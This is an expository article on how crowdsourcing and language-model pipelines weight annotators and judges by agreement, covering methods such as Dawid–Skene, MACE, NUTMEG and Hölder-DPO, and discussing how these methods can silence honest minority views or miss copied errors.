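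Most of these methods rely on two assumptions. *Source consistency* means that a source is equally likely to be right about every item. A website could violate this by being less accurate about some kinds of fact than others, so some methods rate each kind separately. *Source independence* means that sources make their own observations instead of copying one another. If ten sites repeat one copied mistake, a method that assumes independence treats them as ten separate confirmations.

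Researchers detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two sites that list the same wrong birthplaces for several people probably share an origin, whereas they may have found correct birthplaces separately. Li and colleagues note that this method doesn't work when sites copy from an accurate source, because there are few mistakes to find.

It can also fail when a bad source has many copies. The software identifies mistakes by comparing answers with its current estimate of the truth. If the copiers are in the majority, their answers become the estimate, so their mistakes go undetected. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, demonstrated this by taking real answers from a school science test and adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answers. Once these agents were numerous, a method that looked for shared errors was right only about 46% of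 the time. A method that grouped agents by the model they were built on stayed at about 86%, but it required knowing which model each agent used. If the added agents hid their origin, grouping all agents by how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong, still achieved about 72%.

The results also depend on the initial weights. Most methods begin by weighting every source equally, so their first estimate of the truth is the majority's answer. This works poorly when good information is rare. Li and colleagues cite a task in which 62% of the true answers were found by only one or two of the 18 systems. In such cases, researchers have used a small set of known answers or a trusted outside source to set the initial weights.

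### How well the methods work

For years, comparisons of these methods did not show that any one was clearly best. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) tested 12 of them in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* and found that none was consistently the most accurate. They also thought earlier comparisons had too few known answers, which covered less than 10% of the data.

One of their small examples shows how badly a method can misjudge its sources. Four sources list the employers of four computer scientists, and only one source is right about all four. An algorithm called TruthFinder gave every source nearly the same trust and got one employer right. DEPEN, which allows for copying between sources, got three right, but still gave its highest trust to a source that was right about only one of the three people it covered.

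In 2017, Zheng and colleagues compared 17 algorithms, including simple voting, Dawid–Skene and GLAD, on five real datasets. Again, no algorithm consistently outperformed the others across the datasets, and they concluded that the problem was not fully solved.

More recent tests suggest that estimating annotators' ability is easier than choosing the best method for inferring labels. Wullschleger and colleagues used six crowdsourced datasets with known answers to test GLAD and several models from the theory of exams, which treat annotators as people taking a test with no answer key. On most of the datasets, the ability estimates closely matched those from models that had seen the true answers. The exam models were more stable than most other methods at inferring labels, but the best choice still depended on the dataset.

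Weighting annotators' votes can lose almost all its benefit if the weights are updated by a simple rule. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, studied one such rule from a working system that sorts shop products for price statistics. Each annotator's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted vote and falls by 0.1 when they disagree, but always stays between 0 and 2. Beskorovainyi simulated 12 annotators labelling 1,500 items: five experts, five mediocre annotators and two who were right at most half the time.

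The weights of experts and mediocre annotators both rose to the limit. The weight of someone who agrees with the vote 65% of the time grows by 0.03 per item on average, so it takes only about 33 items to go from 1 to 2. Annotators in the simulation labelled about 375 items each, even with three votes per item. At the limit, an expert counts no more than a mediocre annotator, whereas log-odds weights would give someone with 90% accuracy about three and a half times the weight of someone with 65%.

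With three votes per item, the weighted rule was exactly as accurate as a majority vote, and even the two bad annotators usually ended up near the limit. The software judged each of their votes against a three-vote consensus that included it, and that consensus was wrong on about a fifth of items. With seven votes, the software identified the bad annotators, and the weighted rule beat the majority by about two percentage points. Dawid–Skene beat the majority by six to seven points throughout, but it had the advantage that the simulated annotators made errors independently, as its model assumes.

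In the working system, a classifier trained on the resulting labels can later be added as another voter alongside the annotators. Beskorovainyi warns that the classifier could then reinforce its own errors. Limiting its weight and reserving some items for human annotators might help, but the study did not test either remedy.

### Panels of language models

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the outputs of other models, often with several judges voting. These votes are the kind of data Dawid and Skene's method uses, but the method assumes that judges make errors independently, and language models tend to make the same mistakes.

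Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

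effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of this kind could not raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy or using Dawid–Skene closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that figure, even with access to the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

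When annotators share errors, weighting them by agreement can be less accurate than a majority vote. Berti-Equille tested 13 agents, built on five small language models, on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Six agents used the same weak model and were right 43% to 49% of the time, while four used a stronger one and were right 76% to 83% of the time. A majority vote was right on 62.4% of questions and Dawid–Skene on only 50.0%. Because the six weak agents agreed with one another, Dawid–Skene rated them the most reliable, and its answer matched theirs on 98.8% of questions. The same software was more accurate than the majority vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so the shared errors caused the poor result.

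One remedy is to give all the agents built on the same model about one vote between them. This raised accuracy to 71.6%, but in tests with other sets of agents, it usually lowered accuracy on MMLU when the largest group was also the best. Berti-Equille found no way to tell the two cases apart without known answers. With 20 known answers, using only the agent that did best on them worked better, giving 80.5% accuracy on MMLU. The agents were small, and larger models may share fewer errors, but the result is a strong argument for writing at least a short answer key.

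A single judge can also mistake repetition for agreement. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed language models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one news report of each, and 71% when it saw the same report under the names of three different outlets. For phi4, a larger open model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Telling these two models that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference, though the same note led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject every claim.

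The judge accepted far fewer false claims when detected copies were removed before it saw them. But Metales and colleagues have no solution for outlets that agree to spread a false claim without copying one another's text. Such outlets look independent, and their agreement would raise their ratings under any of these methods.

### A different circle

Trusting annotators according to how much they agree is also circular, but the standard comes from the annotators themselves. If the whole household objected to the scratches, the consensus would change even though the task score would not. A value missing from the score can therefore affect the result without anyone writing a formula for it, as long as enough people care about it.

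Agreement cannot reveal an error that most annotators share. In an example by Zheng and colleagues, three workers judge whether six pairs of product names refer to the same item. The third worker disagrees with the majority least often, so the software gives that worker more weight. The extra weight overturns the majority on one pair, which further improves the third worker's record. The three weights start equal, become 0, 0.41 and 1.10 after one round, and finish at about 0, 0.29 and 16.09. The third worker is right about all six pairs, but the software calculates the weights from the answers alone, so they would have been the same if that worker had been wrong.

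Known answers can break this circle when the question is factual and someone can check it. But some answer keys are themselves based on agreement. Kohli's key was the majority view of 100 human annotators per item, so a judge counted as wrong when it disagreed with most of them. There may be no better standard for questions about the meaning of a sentence. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues make a similar point about artistic judgments and some medical diagnoses, which may have no single objective answer.

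The basic Dawid–Skene model still assumes one true answer for every item. If the household voted on whether sparing the sideboard was worth a longer trip, the model would treat the result as a fact and count honest disagreement as error.

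## What does reliability weighting do to honest minority views?

A model that assumes each item has one right answer gives a low reliability rating to anyone who often disagrees with the other annotators, even if that person is careful and honest.

### A competence score for Ruth

The effect is easy to trace in MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a program that language researchers often use to find crowd workers who click through tasks for the money. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, start from the same difficulty as Dawid and Skene, which they call a "circular problem": they know neither the correct labels nor whom to trust. Their solution is to assume a simple account of how labels come about:

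1. Each item has one true label.
2. On each item, an annotator either tries or doesn't. The probability of trying is the annotator's *competence*, θ.
3. An annotator who tries always gives the true label.
4. An annotator who doesn't try picks a label by habit, such as always choosing the first option, whatever the item is. Hovy and colleagues call this spamming.

The software then searches for the true labels, competences and habits that best explain the data. Hovy and colleagues admit that the third assumption is unrealistic and use it to keep the model simple. But it means that in MACE, the only possible explanation for a label that differs from the estimated truth is that the annotator wasn't trying.

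Suppose Ruth and nine other people label 100 photographs of furniture "damaged" or "fine". Thirty pieces have deep gouges, 30 are unmarked and 40 have a faint scratch. Ruth calls a faint scratch damage and the other nine call it fine, so MACE takes "fine" as the true label for 70 photos, 40 of which Ruth labelled "damaged". Its best fit gives her a competence of 30/70, or 0.43. MACE therefore estimates that she chose "damaged" without looking on 57% of the photos, even though she applied one standard consistently to all 100.

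A simple majority vote would also have overruled her on the faint scratches. The competence score does further harm because it lowers her influence on every other photo, including any where she noticed something the others missed. Some researchers also use these scores to drop people from a dataset.

MACE still estimated annotators' accuracy well on three language tasks with expert answers. Its best version produced scores that correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each annotator got right. The correlations for Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, were between 0.13 and 0.80. Ruth's problem comes from using MACE on a question that has no expert answer.

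Researchers still assume a single truth when they learn from comparisons, the kind of data behind reward models. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each item one reward, r, and each worker a competence, β, between −1 and 1. The probability that a worker prefers item A to item B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

If A's reward is higher by 1, a worker with β = 1 prefers A 73% of the time, and one with β = −1 prefers it only 27% of the time. Shejole and colleagues call the second worker "adversarial", and their method reverses that worker's choices. The method held up well when they added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workers. But in their main test, workers judged which of two faces was older, which a birth date can settle. If workers were comparing two chatbot answers, one with a β near −1 could have the opposite taste.

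### Whom the filters remove

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested what happens when researchers use reliability scores to filter out spammers on questions where honest people differ. They needed data that still included known spammers, which researchers usually throw away. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two were suitable:

- In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. The creators' quality checks had identified 19 of them as spammers.
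- In a survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, 207 workers answered 16 questions about their experience of the work on a seven-point scale. Similar checks had identified 40 as spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues scored the annotators with MACE, Cohen's kappa and CrowdTruth, then removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers. For comparison, they also removed annotators at random.

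CrowdTruth's designers wanted to protect honest disagreement. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) aims to avoid marking workers down because items are ambiguous, or treating items as ambiguous because workers are poor. It scores each worker by multiplying their agreement with other workers by their agreement with the pooled answer, and gives less weight in both measures to items that divide people. That helps when opinion is widely split. It would do little for Ruth, because nine out of ten people agree about the faint scratches, so those photos look clear rather than ambiguous.

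The first measure was accuracy, the share of people a filter classifies correctly as spammers or honest annotators. Since most people are honest, a filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of annotators correctly in DICES and 81% in the survey. Removing a spammer raises accuracy and removing an honest person lowers it. In the survey, no method did better than removing nobody, so at every cut-off at least half of the people it removed were honest. In DICES, MACE and kappa beat that baseline as long as they removed less than 10% of annotators, and they were most accurate at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline.

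The filters also narrowed the range of opinion. Fleisig and colleagues measured this by *entropy*, which is zero when everyone gives an item the same label and highest when the labels are evenly divided. All three methods generally lowered entropy as they removed more people, and CrowdTruth lowered it most. Removing people at random did not lower it.

Less variety could just mean less spam, so the researchers also compared the average label on each item with the average among honest annotators. In the survey, the gap between the two averages hardly changed while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, but grew when they removed more. In DICES, CrowdTruth widened the gap much faster than the other methods. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that it is best to remove fewer than 5% of annotators. But 5% is about six people in DICES and ten in the survey, so even a perfect filter would leave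 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES and 30 of the 40 in the survey.

The methods did badly partly because they are designed to detect the wrong behaviour. Most of the real spammers gave labels much like everyone else's. The few who stood out were less random than honest annotators and tended to repeat the same answer. On a subjective question, this can look like reliability. Suppose that honest opinion on every question splits 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with an honest annotator 50% of the time. Two honest annotators agree only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), so a filter based on agreement would remove honest people first.

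Tests with simulated spammers confirmed the pattern. All three methods were good at finding spammers who answered at random, but CrowdTruth and kappa failed to find those who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE found all of these in DICES but did as badly as the other two methods in the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. The spammers there always gave the answer MACE inferred to be correct, so it rated them as more competent than the honest workers.

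The study used only two datasets, and the quality checks that identified the spammers may have made mistakes. It also did not examine which honest people the filters removed, beyond the effect on the spread of opinion. Still, it is the most direct evidence available that these filters can remove honest dissenters and keep spammers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using other signs, such as time spent on the task and answers to unambiguous test questions, and Ruth would pass both of these checks.

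### Some disagreement is error

Much disagreement seems to be real. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement about what a sentence implies persists as more people give their judgment, and that noise alone can't explain it. A designer might respond by keeping every label, but that would also keep the spam and the mistakes people make when they misread a question or press the wrong button.

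*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated errors from honest disagreement by having annotators check their own work. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 500 pairs, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason.

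One pair began with a statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. Four annotators judged whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One said yes but later rejected that answer, as did the other three. Another said that the two sentences contradicted each other and also later changed their mind, although two colleagues still found the reasoning sound. The remaining two answered that the text gave no maximum price, and all four accepted this.

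By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels, or 14.7%, were errors. Without them, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried to find the errors by ranking labels according to how few annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 labels ranked most suspicious, 42 were errors, nearly three times the overall rate, but each of the other 58 was upheld by at least one annotator who had chosen it. Deleting all 100 would therefore have removed more acceptable labels than errors.

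In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data and found that the choice of standard changes which labels look wrong. On ambiguous items, annotators had about nine times the usual odds of differing from the consensus, but only about two-thirds of the usual odds of later rejecting their own label. Chew and colleagues used the annotators' labels to decide which items were ambiguous, which makes the first figure less striking. They also found that certain pairs of annotators tended to approve each other's reasoning, as one would expect if people had different but coherent interpretations. They warn that this could also come from a shared shortcut or from some annotators knowing more than others.

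Asking people to check their own work is fairer to Ruth than comparing her with the majority, since she would confirm that a faint scratch is damage. But it takes a lot of time, as each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling the 500 pairs and another 15 judging the labels. It also finds only the mistakes that people recognise, so someone with a firm misunderstanding would pass, as would a spammer who approved everything.

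### One truth for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) separates disagreement from error using only labels and some information about the annotators. It changes one assumption in MACE by allowing an item to have a different true label for each subpopulation, rather than a single true label. In the model, an annotator who tries always gives the true label of their own group. If Ruth belonged to a group whose members all counted faint scratches as damage, her competence would be close to 1, and a careless member of the same group would still get a low score.

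To test this, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels. The two groups had opposite opinions on a chosen share of the items, and each annotator had some probability of ignoring the item and answering at random.

As the groups disagreed on more items, MACE, Dawid–Skene, majority voting and two other methods remained accurate about the majority's opinions but became less accurate about the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The correlations were similar in the two groups, but MACE could still be unfair to the minority, because a correlation within a group measures only how well the software ranks its members and would not reveal whether it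 rated all of them too low.

NUTMEG was still less accurate about the minority than about the majority, mostly for lack of data. With five annotators per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items have no minority annotator (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so NUTMEG has to estimate the minority's opinion from similar items. Even when one minority annotator is present, it is impossible to tell from a single label whether the group disagrees or that person made a mistake. In a second simulation, accuracy reached 92% for a 30% minority with five labels per item, but stayed below that for a 10% minority even with 15. People with rare views are therefore the hardest to protect by this method, unless the designers recruit more of them.

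Ivey and colleagues then used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. They trained language models on the labels that each method produced and tested how well the models predicted the spread of new annotators' ratings within each group. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than those from MACE or majority voting. They also did better than every annotator's labels unfiltered, which supports filtering. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think the disagreement there did not follow group lines. For example, some people of any age may find an encouraging remark offensive if it contains a swear word.

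### Who chooses the groups?

The offensiveness result shows how much NUTMEG depends on choosing groups that match the disagreement. If the household sorted people by age, and Ruth was the only one in her age group who minded faint scratches, NUTMEG would rate her much as MACE did, because the assumption of a single truth would apply within her group and she would still be the exception. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary internally, and say they left this out to focus on differences between groups.

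Making the groups smaller helps only up to a point. If every annotator were a group of one, each label could be that person's true opinion, and the software would have no way to detect a mistake. It has to assume that some people should agree in order to identify errors, and the designer decides which people.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how they label, which avoids relying on demographic categories and the personal data they require. This could put Ruth with people who share her standard, whatever their age. But the spammers who stood out in Fleisig and Orlikowski's study gave nearly fixed answers. Spammers who kept choosing the same answer would agree with one another almost perfectly, so software could wrongly group them as a community with a distinctive point of view.

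Another approach is to consider who is affected. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system that predicts which group an offensive remark targets and then how members of that group would rate it. They argue that these people would suffer the harm and probably know most about it, yet may be too few among the annotators to win a vote. This is a reason to listen to a particular minority without treating every dissenter as better informed. The approach works less well when it is unclear who is affected or when members of the targeted group disagree.

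Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, train a model to predict each annotator's labels separately, without grouping them. On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions, this matched or outperformed training on majority labels. It also better predicted when people would disagree, which could help a website decide which posts to send to a human moderator. But the method needs many labels from each person (an average of about 4,800 in the hate-speech data), and it learns a careless annotator's habits just as well as a thoughtful annotator's opinions.

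Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues still take a majority vote of the predicted labels when they need a single answer. A dissenter's view is kept until that vote, but it can then be outvoted, just as it would have been at the start. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods that preserve disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that most fairness evaluations in this field are descriptive rather than normative. They can show that a model predicts one group's opinions less well than another's, but not whose opinion should decide whether a post stays up.

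## How do language-model developers weight feedback by the score it produces?

A developer with thousands of conflicting judgments can use software to set how much each one counts. The software trains a model on the judgments, measures the model's score, and gives more weight to the judgments that improve the score. The score usually comes from separate examples that the developer has set aside, so whether the method is circular depends on where those examples came from.

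### Two levels of training

The calculation places one optimization inside another:

- The inner step trains the model on weighted data, so examples with more weight have more effect on it.
- The outer step measures the trained model's loss on a separate *validation set* and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

*LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this to ordinary text rather than human feedback, but its explanation of why the outer step needs its own data holds for both. If software adjusted the weights to lower the training loss, it could set every weight to zero, which would eliminate the loss without teaching the model anything.

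To see which weights rise, write gᵢ for the *gradient* of example i, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise its loss on that example fastest. Training moves the parameters θ the opposite way, in a step of size α:

θ′ = θ − α(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …)

If gᵥ is the gradient of the validation loss at the new parameters, the chain rule gives the effect of each weight:

change in validation loss per unit of wᵢ = −α(gᵥ · gᵢ)

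The product gᵥ · gᵢ is positive when training on the example and training on the validation set would change the model's parameters in similar directions. An example therefore gains weight if learning from it helps with the validation examples, and loses weight if it hurts. The formula contains no term for whether a label is correct.

Suppose the household robot learns one number, the gap it should leave between itself and the furniture. Ben's examples all show a gap of 5 cm and Ruth's a gap of 45 cm. If their weights add up to 1 and the inner step takes the weighted average, the robot learns this gap:

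gap = 5 + 40 × Ruth's weight

The outer step sets Ruth's weight to 0 if the validation examples average 5 cm, 0.25 if they average 15 cm, and 1 if they average 45 cm. What Ruth and Ben taught the robot didn't change between these cases, so whoever picked the validation examples decided how much Ruth's teaching counted.

### Whoever picks the validation set picks the values

Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, 2026) tried data weighting on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Each item is a pair of chatbot answers, from which a person has chosen the more helpful or less harmful one. Qiu and colleagues split the training answers into a "chosen" group and a "rejected" group, and filled the validation set with chosen answers only. They note that an effective method should then give the chosen group more weight.

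The researchers were mainly interested in the optimization. Most methods for the outer step need the formula that the inner step is minimizing, while theirs changes one weight at a time and observes how the trained model changes. It reduced the loss about as far as methods with full access to the inner step did. But as a test of feedback, the experiment's outcome was settled in advance, because the researchers had already decided that the chosen answers were the good ones.

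The experiment shows two limits of the approach. The software can almost ignore a group's feedback but can't reverse it, as REPaIR can, because the formula that converts its raw settings into weights keeps every weight above zero. The method also has to train one more model than there are weights in every round, which means three models for two groups but 1,001 for a thousand annotators with a weight each. Qiu and colleagues recommend it for problems with a moderate number of weights, and suggest adjusting a random selection of them when there are more.

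In *A Tale of Two Problems*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) used five validation sets at once, one for each criterion in their dataset, HelpSteer. Each answer in HelpSteer has scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In one experiment, they trained a reward model on coherence scores, verbosity scores and random scores for the same answers. In another, they trained a small language model on a group of answers with high average scores and a group with low ones.

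Zhang and colleagues set the importance of each of the five losses with a *preference vector*, five positive numbers that add up to 1. The software multiplies each loss by its number and works on reducing the largest result. They usually gave one criterion 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, so the software would switch to another criterion only if its loss was at least 96 times as large. When they moved the 0.96 to a different criterion and left the training data alone, they generally got a model that did better on that criterion. The value of an annotator who prefers long answers could therefore depend on which vector the developers chose.

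In the reward-model experiment, complexity and verbosity behaved like each other but unlike the other three criteria. Zhang and colleagues think this is because these two criteria concern length and redundancy, while the others concern content.

An advantage of a preference vector is that somebody has to write down how much each criterion counts, a decision that is only implicit in the choice of examples for a single validation set. But the vector covers only criteria that have a validation set. None of the five criteria in HelpSteer is about harm, so an annotator who marked down dangerous advice would be given more weight only if doing so happened to improve scores on those five, much as Ruth's weight depended on r in the two-teacher model. A fixed validation set can also go out of date as the model changes, unless experts keep adding new judgments.

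### What "clean" means

Researchers often describe the validation set as clean and the training data as noisy. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, two-level weighting can produce the same result as training on clean data. The inner level uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

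The central step of the proof is short. Suppose a share q of the noisy labels prefers answer A to answer B. The software gives those labels a weight of g₊ and the labels for B a weight of g₋. Setting the derivative of the inner loss to zero shows that the trained model will favour A with these odds:

odds of A = (q × g₊) / ((1 − q) × g₋)

If 60% of the labels but 80% of the clean judgments prefer A, equal weights give A odds of 1.5 when the odds should be 4. The outer step can correct this by counting each label for A about 2.7 times as much as each label for B.

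That correction is right if some annotators pressed the wrong button. But suppose nobody did, and 40% of the annotators really prefer B, while the developer took the clean set from a group in which only 20% do. The software would make the same adjustment. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees only that the model will match the clean set, whether or not the clean set matches what people want.

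### Valuing one judgment or one source

An *influence function* estimates how a small increase in one example's weight would change the trained model. This avoids training a new model to test each judgment, which would take far too long. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such functions to measure how human feedback affects a reward model's performance. In the paper's experiments, the method detected labellers' biases and could guide non-experts towards experts' judgments.

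This can help when the experts know more, for example about whether a medical answer is correct. It is less helpful when they simply want something different. If the robot's makers served as the experts, training Ruth with an influence function could lead her to label trips as they would, and the household would lose the information it needed from her.

*Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, measure the contribution of a whole source. The calculation adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the result changes when a given source joins. Suppose the robot saves 10 seconds a trip when it learns from Ben alone, loses 6 when it learns from Ruth alone, and saves 6 when it learns from both.

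- Ben adds 10 if he comes first and 12 if he joins Ruth, so his value is 11.
- Ruth adds −6 if she comes first and −4 if she joins Ben, so her value is −5.

Now suppose the household rates the same three robots by everything it cares about, and gives them −4, 4 and 5 points. Ben's value becomes −1.5 and Ruth's becomes 6.5. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a source's value is relative to the chosen measure. Calculating these values for n sources takes 2ⁿ − 1 rounds of training, which is 1,023 for ten sources.

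### Overruling people by committee

Other researchers used existing models to check the human labels directly. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) assembled a committee of eight reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test of such models. Each model scored both answers in every pair in HH-RLHF, and the researchers counted how many models scored the answer the person had chosen higher than the other.

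| Models that agreed with the person | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The top two rows add up to about 26% of the data, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign of "a high degree of unreliability". For harmlessness, the same two rows add up to 39%.

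To find out why people and models disagreed, the researchers had three annotators re-examine 40 pairs from each group and explain their choices. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, options the original labellers did not have.

When no model agreed with the original label, the labeller had often made a clear mistake. For example, one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the labeller preferred an answer that recommended asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and some toys. Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs in this group where most of the new annotators opposed the original label. They attributed 64% to mislabelling and 18% to subjective questions or differences in people's criteria and thresholds. In the remaining 18%, both answers were bad.

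When the three annotators disagreed with one another, only 2% of cases involved mislabelling, and 94% came from differences in taste, criteria or thresholds. For example, one answer about things to do in San Diego recommended Legoland and the zoo, and the other recommended shopping and craft beer. Even a careful labeller couldn't know which answer would be better for a stranger.

Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the dataset with three rules:

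- If no model agreed with the person, they reversed the label.
- If one to three models agreed and the pair was about harmlessness, they deleted it, because in many of these pairs both answers were bad.
- They kept everything else, including most of the pairs on which people might reasonably differ.

These rules are more careful than discarding every label that conflicts with the committee's scores, but the first one records people as preferring answers they had rejected. It reverses every label in the group, even though the new annotators found the rejected answer better in most but not all of these cases. In the household, this would be like the software recording that Ruth favoured the short route because eight robots trained in other people's homes all favoured it.

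The second rule deletes nearly a third of the harmlessness comparisons, or about 8% of the whole dataset. Deleting a comparison loses little when both answers explain how to cheat in an exam. But the committee's judgments also matched the new annotators' less well on harmlessness than on helpfulness, so the rule removes human judgments where the models were worse at predicting what people think.

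### Who judged the cleaned data?

Yeh and colleagues trained one language model on the original data and another on the cleaned data. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o judged their answers to 100 prompts and rated the cleaned-data model at least as good on 77% of them. A ninth reward model gave the cleaned-data model an average reward of 7.32, compared with 5.30 for the original-data model. The cleaned-data model also predicted 83% of the preferences in its test set, while the original-data model predicted 72% in its own.

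None of these comparisons measured which model people preferred. The third is particularly weak because it tested each model on a test set from that model's own version of the data. Cleaning reverses or removes labels that most of the committee disagreed with, so it could make the test set easier to predict even if those labels were correct.

The reward scores suggest a further problem. Yeh and colleagues also tried a cruder method that reversed every label that fewer than four models agreed with, including those that reflected honest differences. It earned 7.40, slightly more than their own method. The reward model apparently did not penalize replacing a quarter of the human judgments with those of other reward models.

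The committee's eight reward models were not very independent either. At least five had been trained partly on HH-RLHF, the dataset they were used to evaluate, and seven were built on Llama or Mistral models. As with Kohli's panel of language models, their unanimous agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their committee of models may differ from people's true preferences. They also suggest a better use for it: asking annotators to recheck a label when every model disagrees with it. The person who recommended consulting the dog would probably change their mind, but someone with a reason for an unusual choice could keep their label.

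### Finding mistakes without a committee

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) presents Hölder-DPO, a method that changes how strongly a surprising label affects training. It needs neither a committee nor a clean validation set.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the answer a person chose. In ordinary DPO, the pull of a label on the model is proportional to 1 − p, so the labels that the model finds least likely pull hardest. Hölder-DPO uses a different loss for each label. At the default setting, it is:

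loss = 2p³ − 3p²

With this loss, a label's pull is proportional to p²(1 − p)². A label with a p of 0.01 has about a six-hundredth of the pull of one with a p of 0.5. In DPO, it would have nearly twice the pull of the other label. Statisticians call a method *redescending* if an observation's influence falls to zero as it becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that their method has this property and that the earlier versions of DPO they examined do not.

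The method then looks for mistakes in three steps:

1. It trains the model with the new loss.
2. It estimates what share of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels have had almost no influence, the model describes only the correct ones, and the software can estimate how much of the data that description covers.
3. It ranks the labels by p and flags that share of them from the bottom of the list.

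Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method, which has no access to the correct labels, by reversing labels at random. On pairs of film reviews with 40% of the labels reversed, 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong, but it estimated that only 24% of all the labels were wrong. Raising a setting called γ from its default of 2 to 6 increased that estimate to 41%, and raising it to 8 gave 44%. On chatbot conversations, both the estimates and the flags were nearly perfect.

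### What Hölder-DPO assumes

The theory assumes that a single hidden reward explains everyone's correct preferences. It also assumes that incorrect labels are correct ones that have been flipped, that fewer than half of the labels are flipped, and that a model that matched the true reward would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. Random reversals of clear-cut comparisons fit these assumptions. In the film-review test, the researchers had first removed every pair of answers with similar rewards, leaving only clear-cut comparisons.

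Hölder-DPO makes honest disagreement look like labelling error. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the other 20% prefer B. Ordinary DPO would settle on a probability of 0.8 for A, which describes the group correctly. The average Hölder-DPO loss is lower at a probability of 1 (about −0.80) than at 0.8 (about −0.74), so training pushes the model towards certainty that A is better. The model then assigns a probability p near zero to the labels from the other 20%, so they look like mistakes. At the default setting, the same thing happens even with a split of 55 to 45.

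This is a form of agreement-based trust, even though the software never compares annotators with one another. Unlike MACE, it flags single labels without automatically lowering the weight of the annotator's other labels. But Fujisawa and colleagues suggest that the flags could help to evaluate annotators, in which case a dissenter's other labels could lose weight too.

On the unaltered HH-RLHF data, the method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Yeh and colleagues' committee mostly opposed a similar share, 26%, but the two figures measure different things, and neither shows that the labellers made mistakes. Both teams read the examples and noticed that, on requests a chatbot ought to refuse, both answers often gave the harmful information, so the labellers had no good option. A "both are bad" button would solve that problem more directly than any method of weighting.

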